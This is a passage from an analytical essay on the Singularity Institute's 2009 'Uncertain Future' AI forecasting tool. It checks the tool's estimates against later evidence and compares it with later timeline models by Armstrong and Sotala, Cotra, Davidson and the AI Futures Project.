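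Moore's forecast of a levelling-off looked right for a while. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) found that tenfold growth in computing power per dollar had recently been taking 10 to 16 years, instead of the five that a doubling every 18 months implies. Growth then recovered, at least for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 their performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Progress was almost flat until mid-2024 and then sped up as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016. On the tool's question, Gelsinger's forecast is therefore holding up, and Moore's range has passed without a levelling-off. However, the two sets of figures measure different hardware, and the recovery might not extend to ordinary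 processors.

### Genes and wars

The tool's embryo-selection questions needed two technologies, cheap genome sequencing and artificial sperm and eggs. Cheap sequencing arrived as the cost of a human genome fell from roughly $100 million in 2001 to about $1,000 with a later generation of machines. Molteni (2018), in *Now You Can Sequence Your Whole Genome for Just $200*, reported an offer at $200. Such offers can be below cost, but the price had clearly fallen below $1,000.

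Scientists still cannot make human sperm and eggs from stem cells reliably enough for parents to use, which makes this the clearest failure among the tool's built-in estimates. In 2008 the Hinxton Group, a panel of stem-cell researchers and ethicists, expected scientists to make them within 5 to 15 years, but warned that the pace of progress was hard to predict. The institute ignored the warning and turned the range into a curve with 90% of its probability between 2013 and 2023, which leaves about a 1 in 200 chance of a wait beyond 2026. (The FAQ shortened the range further, to 2013–2018.) Two other buttons gave 86% and 96% for success by 2026. The failure is awkward for the institute because the Hinxton statement was a considered forecast by specialists, unlike the passing remarks elsewhere on the site.

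Events have hardly tested the estimates of nuclear war. The Stanford professor Martin Hellman put the risk of war between major nuclear powers at about 1% a year, and the institute gave this a 90% range of 0.2% to 5%. At a steady 1% a year, there would be an 85% chance of no war between 2010 and 2026, so the absence of one is weak evidence about the estimate. Another button used a survey about nuclear terrorism, although the question was about a war severe enough to set AI back by decades.

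### What the questions left out

The systems that now lead the field don't fit neatly into either of the tool's two categories, neuromorphic and non-neuromorphic AI. They are large neural networks, which engineers train by adjusting billions of numbers until the network performs well on huge amounts of data. The engineers don't need to understand how the finished program works, which matches the main way the institute described neuromorphic AI. But they don't copy a brain, and no theory of intelligence guides the design in the way the institute imagined for non-neuromorphic AI. The FAQ allowed for grey areas between the two categories but expected programmers to commit to one approach or the other.

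The distinction matters because the tool used hardware and money only to calculate when neuromorphic AI would arrive. For non-neuromorphic AI, the user entered a single arrival date. According to Epoch AI, scale has been the main driver of AI progress, and the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A user in 2009 who foresaw this could have accounted for it only by guessing how it would affect that date.

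The tool also included an estimate of the computing power needed to run a brain, but not of the computation needed to train a system. That omission makes sense for a copied brain, since the original has already done the learning, but a neural network has to be trained from scratch. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. A computer with Kurzweil's 10^14.5 operations per second would need about 50,000 years to do that, and one with the Bostrom button's 10^19.3 would need about nine months. Even if Kurzweil's figure is right for running a mind, it could be a poor guide to when anyone could train one.

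The help page *How much money will be available for the most well-funded neuromorphic AI* suggested figures from $1 million or less to $500 million for the best-funded project's computers. The top figure was for a case in which funders came to see AI as immensely valuable and treated it like the $3 billion Human Genome Project. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, which is within the range. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is close to $40 billion a year, or about 80 times the institute's highest figure. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic is not copying a brain and spends part of the money on running models for customers. Still, its spending grew about ninetyfold in three years, and a forecast that assumed a constant budget would miss most of such growth.

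The tool had users think carefully about improvements in chips but held spending constant, which caused a larger error than any mistake about Moore's law could have. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year, while chip performance per dollar grows 1.49 times a year. Multiplied together, these roughly account for the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, most of which comes from spending. Spending can't grow this fast for long, though. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that speeding up the production of computing power much further would require dramatic economic changes.

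The last omission is AI that helps with AI research. In The Uncertain Future, research could speed up only through embryo selection or other ways of enhancing human intelligence. The tool treated AI as either absent or fully human-level, so a partly capable AI could not help build a better one. Anthropic estimated that the share of its research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude also wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, as Infobae reported in October 2026 in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*.

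A user could have stretched the question about other enhancement technologies to cover AI assistants. But as *A9 Math* explains, the logarithm of that multiplier changes linearly from 2010 to 2070. If a user expected it to reach ten by 2070, it would be only 1.8 in 2026, and no setting could make it jump within six months. It also depended only on the date, so it would have been the same whether AI was progressing quickly or had stalled.

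## What became of the tool and the method

The Singularity Institute had built most of The Uncertain Future before it presented the idea in Spain. The institute's *Uncertain Future*, a short file that accompanies the code, dates the main work to the summer of 2008 and lists Bryan Bishop and Michael Blume as developers alongside the paper's five authors. The institute announced the release on 12 December 2009. Around then, Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (2009) offered volunteers room and board, and its sample projects included editing and publicizing the site. An early front page, the Singularity Institute's *The Uncertain Future*, described the tool as still in beta.

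The evidence of how people used the tool is thin and comes mostly from forum posts. One user entered deliberately wide ranges and got a 70% chance of AI copied from the brain by 2070, about 90% for AI of any kind, and 48% for a disaster that curtails research. The median date for the end of business as usual was around 2029. The later business as usual ended, the more likely AI was to be the cause, so the user wondered whether the best policy was to prevent disasters and delay work on AI. The institute had wanted people to reason like this, from their own numbers to a policy. But the user didn't fully endorse the numbers, because some of the user's beliefs couldn't be entered, such as that a small nuclear exchange might increase military research. Another user gave up because the script worked poorly on their operating system and, after about the sixth question, no longer included explanations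 of the values to enter.

The project released its code under the GPL, a licence that lets anyone reuse and change it, according to *The Uncertain Future Forecasting Project Goes Open-Source* (2011). Few people seem to have done so. A copy appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub on 27 April 2012 and last changed two days later, according to Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry *Uncertain Future*. By January 2025, one other user had forked it, or made their own copy to work on.

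The questionnaire was a Java applet, a small program that runs in a browser through a plug-in. By 2013 a user had asked for a version without applets, since browsers were phasing them out. The front page of The Uncertain Future later showed the institute's new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but still listed Java 6 or later as a requirement. Chrome dropped support for the plug-in in 2015 and Firefox in 2017, so the questionnaire can't run in an ordinary browser today, even if its pages load.

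The institute wrote a grant proposal for improving the tool, but there is no sign that it built the shared modelling platform Rayhawk and colleagues had hoped for. Its priorities had changed. In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, announced a shift from building a community to doing research, with priority given to mathematics for "Friendly AI", meaning AI with safe goals.

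### Collecting predictions instead of modelling them

The institute kept studying AI forecasts. Two of its researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each of the 95 to one year. They used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the stated year if a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance.

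Replacing each range with its midpoint made the predictions easy to compare, but it discarded the uncertainty that the 2009 paper had asked forecasters to state. John McCarthy's "five to 500 years", for example, would become 252 years, although his point was that nobody knew.

Predictions 50 years apart were common. Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 of the predictions as coming from experts, and 21 of those (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. Of the 33 from non-experts, 13 (39%) did the same. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from non-experts' forecasts and from past failures. They also tested whether forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data didn't support this idea, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years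 of the forecaster's expected death.

The conclusion about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each prediction was reached, in which "expert authority" was one of eight possible answers. That answer was recorded for 62 predictions, the same number they had attributed to experts. Kurzweil and Moravec were each counted as an expert in one entry and a non-expert in another. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

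Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them. Among researchers working directly on human-level AI, 54% of predictions put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% among other AI researchers, 47% among futurists and 13% among everyone else. The groups are small, but the people trying to build human-level AI were the most optimistic. The data can't show whether they knew more or had chosen the work because they were optimists. The tendency to place AI about 20 years away holds up better after the correction. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the same collection, forecasters before and after 2000 expected similar waits.

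The institute concluded in its December 2012 newsletter that people should widen their confidence intervals and make plans that allow for not knowing. Muehlhauser developed this idea in MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013). According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* (2014), he thought nobody should be confident that human-level AI would take less than 30 years, or that it would take more than 100. He also thought extrapolating from hardware would probably fail because software was the bottleneck. To forecast better, he recommended, among other things, stating numbers and breaking complex questions into simpler ones, as the tool had done. The advice is sensible but hard to use, because it rules out confidence at both ends without giving a probability for any particular decade.

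### Cotra's biological anchors

Muehlhauser returned to the subject in a 2015 report for Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy. He wrote that Katja Grace and Paul Christiano had published much of the best recent forecasting at AI Impacts, and that it built on earlier work by MIRI, Kurzweil, Moravec and others. He was crediting MIRI's forecasting in general, not The Uncertain Future. Later models resemble the tool in places, but that may only be because they were built to answer the same question.

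The best known of them is Ajeya Cotra's, which Open Philanthropy circulated in 2020. Cotra asked when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. This is a higher bar than the 2009 tool's human-level AI. The condition in year t is

dollars available × computing power per dollar ≥ computation needed to train the AI with that year's methods

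The quantity on the right is the total computation used in training, whereas the tool's similar hardware condition concerned the speed needed to run a finished brain model. Cotra estimated this total from six biological comparisons, which she called anchors. The lowest is the computation a human brain performs while maturing, about 10^24 operations if it performs about 10^15 per second for about 10^9 seconds (32 years). The highest, about 10^41 operations, covers all the nervous systems in the evolutionary line that led to humans. Three anchors in between extrapolate the computation needed to train a neural network about as capable as a brain, and differ in how long the network must act before it learns whether it did well. The last uses the human genome as a guide to how many adjustable numbers the network needs.

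Cotra gave each anchor a weight and left 10% for the possibility that none of them was high enough, which produced a very wide distribution. The other inputs were trends. In her main estimates, the price of computation halved about every two and a half years, better algorithms halved the computation needed every two to three years, and spending on the largest training run doubled every two years after 2025 until it reached about 1% of US output. If algorithms also take two and a half years per halving, the three trends together multiply effective computing power by 2^(4+4+5), or about 8,000, in a decade. Once spending reaches about 1% of output and grows only with the economy, the other two trends multiply it by about 256 in a decade.

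Letting the budget grow along a chosen path was a better simplification than the tool's constant budget.

Cotra's 2020 model gave about an 8% chance that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. These figures depend on the assumed trends. With inputs from the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament on risks to humanity, the same page reports chances of about 3%, 20% and 61%. In 2020, Cotra gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Two years later she moved that date to 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough.

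Grok 4's training run partly tested Cotra's lowest anchor, an estimate of the computation in a human upbringing. The run used about 500 times that amount without producing transformative AI. Either today's methods learn far less efficiently than a child, which Cotra had allowed for by raising the figure, or transformative AI also requires something other than computation.

### Yudkowsky's objection

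Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was wrong. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is a dialogue between himself and imagined versions of earlier forecasters, beginning with Moravec in 1988. In Yudkowsky's telling, Moravec forecasts that supercomputers will reach 10^13 operations per second around 2010, estimates that a brain needs about as much, and concludes that strong AI will arrive around then. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, close to the forecast date, but strong AI did not follow.

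Yudkowsky explains that the date depends on three things: how much computing power exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a given level of knowledge requires. Only the first has a trend that anyone can extrapolate. Measuring the brain's computation wouldn't determine the third, because a builder who understood intelligence well could make an equally capable mind that used fewer operations. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain has to perform an enormous number of operations in parallel, while a chip can perform a billion steps one after another. Yudkowsky also estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than physics permits.

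He compares the argument from operations to an argument from energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI arrives when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

Cotra's model lets the computing requirement fall as algorithms improve. Yudkowsky objected that it falls along a smooth curve, while the advances that matter are new methods that change what computing power can do, and a trend can't predict when the next one will come. He also observed that a median of 2050 was 30 years away in 2020, about as far off as many earlier forecasts had put AI. He expected AI before then but wouldn't name a year.

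The argument applies more strongly to The Uncertain Future, in which better knowledge of the brain never reduced the computing power needed. But Yudkowsky still saw a use for probability distributions. He wrote that someone who can't find a model that makes sharp predictions should put numbers on their uncertainty instead of listing "what-ifs".

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that he valued the anchors mainly as bounds. Someone who doubts that they can predict a particular year can still think AI is unlikely to need more computation than evolution used, and estimate when that much will be affordable. This is a good answer to the watts comparison, because the 20-watt figure sets no such bound, but it gives up most of the precision that made the model attractive. Other defenders argued that computing power deserves most of the attention because it has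 changed the most, while the number of researchers has grown slowly. A critic answered that researchers determine how fast algorithms improve, so even a constant number of them produces a growing stock of knowledge.

AI's progress since 2021 partly supports each side. Most of it has come from scale, as one would expect from a model based on computing power. But it has also been faster than Cotra's original median forecast suggested, and within two years she had begun to move that date earlier.

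### AI that speeds up its own development

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model of what happens on the way to full automation. The inputs include the computation needed to train an AI that can do every cognitive task in the economy, how much less is needed for an AI that can do a fifth of them, how investment responds to progress, and how quickly research runs into diminishing returns. Unlike the 2009 tool, the model includes a feedback loop in which AI, as it takes over more tasks, adds to the labour that designs chips and algorithms and so brings the next level of automation closer.

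The main output is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of those tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson put about a 25% chance on less than a year, 50% on less than three years and 80% on less than ten. These figures are sensitive to how much more training computation the second level needs than the first, which nobody had measured.

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, used feedback of this kind in the forecasts that accompanied its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. They centred on the date of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the programming work of a leading AI company. One method extended a trend in the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In an accelerating version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling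 takes a time T, then n doublings take

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T × (1 − 0.9^n)

and the task length becomes infinite after 10T.

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal criticized this curve and much else. One objection was that the arrival date it predicts hardly depends on how capable AI is at the start. An AI ten doublings short of the goal reaches it after 6.5T, while one twenty doublings short, which can handle only tasks about a thousandth as long, reaches it after 8.8T. That gap is 2.3T, whereas with steady doubling it would be 10T. Titotal also argued that the curve fitted past progress badly and that the published code contained mistakes.

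Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, accepted and corrected some of the errors but defended the assumption of acceleration. He argued that if AI will one day do any task a person can, however long, its task length must become unlimited at some finite date, which can't happen through steady doubling. This is a fair argument for some acceleration, but it doesn't show that the acceleration has already begun or that 10% is the right figure, and the forecast depended heavily on both.

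The project replaced the model at the end of 2025. The new version uses computing power, human research labour and the AI's own contribution, which it divides into writing code and choosing which experiments to run. It calculates dates for the full automation of coding and for later stages up to superintelligence. The date for automated coding is a few years later than before, largely because the new model estimates that AI will speed up research less before coding is fully automated. The AI Futures Project's website now has an interactive version where, as in 2009, visitors can change the assumptions and see how the forecast changes.

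### The return of the detailed story

*AI 2027* is the kind of forecast the Singularity Institute had warned against. It describes month by month how a fictional American company automates its research while China steals its AI, and then gives two endings, one in which the leading developers slow down and one in which they race. Kokotajlo and his co-authors argued that writing a whole scenario made them notice questions and connections they would otherwise have missed, a use of scenarios that Tversky and Kahneman had accepted in 1983. Kokotajlo's team also argued that concrete claims let people check later who was right, but this resolves the institute's complaint about Kurzweil only if the team also says how probable the story is.

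The AI Futures Project did more of this than most futurists. According to its *About Us* page, a separate timelines forecast accompanied the story, and the forecasting company FutureSearch supplied independent estimates. The project offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality rival scenario.

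They also explored other branches through tabletop exercises, in which people act out the events. More than a dozen exercises informed the scenario, and the project has since developed a standard four-hour version for 8 to 14 players. It begins in the story's April 2027, the last point that its designers say "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". Most runs end with superintelligence, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. The exercises help people consider more than one course of events, but the share of games that end in war isn't the probability of war, because every game starts from the same assumed state and the players know what the exercise is about.

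Many readers took the scenario for a prediction anyway. In November 2025 its authors added a note to the website saying that they had considered 2027 the single most likely year, with median dates somewhat later. These are consistent, because a distribution with a long upper tail usually peaks before its median. But a reader who sees a year in the title and a vivid account of what happens in it is unlikely to look for the tail in the technical appendix. When the authors published later dates, some journalists treated the change as the postponement of a failed prophecy.

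The project still writes scenarios, and its home page now puts the distributions first. The page plots each team member's probabilities for when AI will fully automate software engineering, beside the links to the project's stories. A bracket on the plot marks the dates assumed by the five plans in the project's newer work, *AI 2040*.
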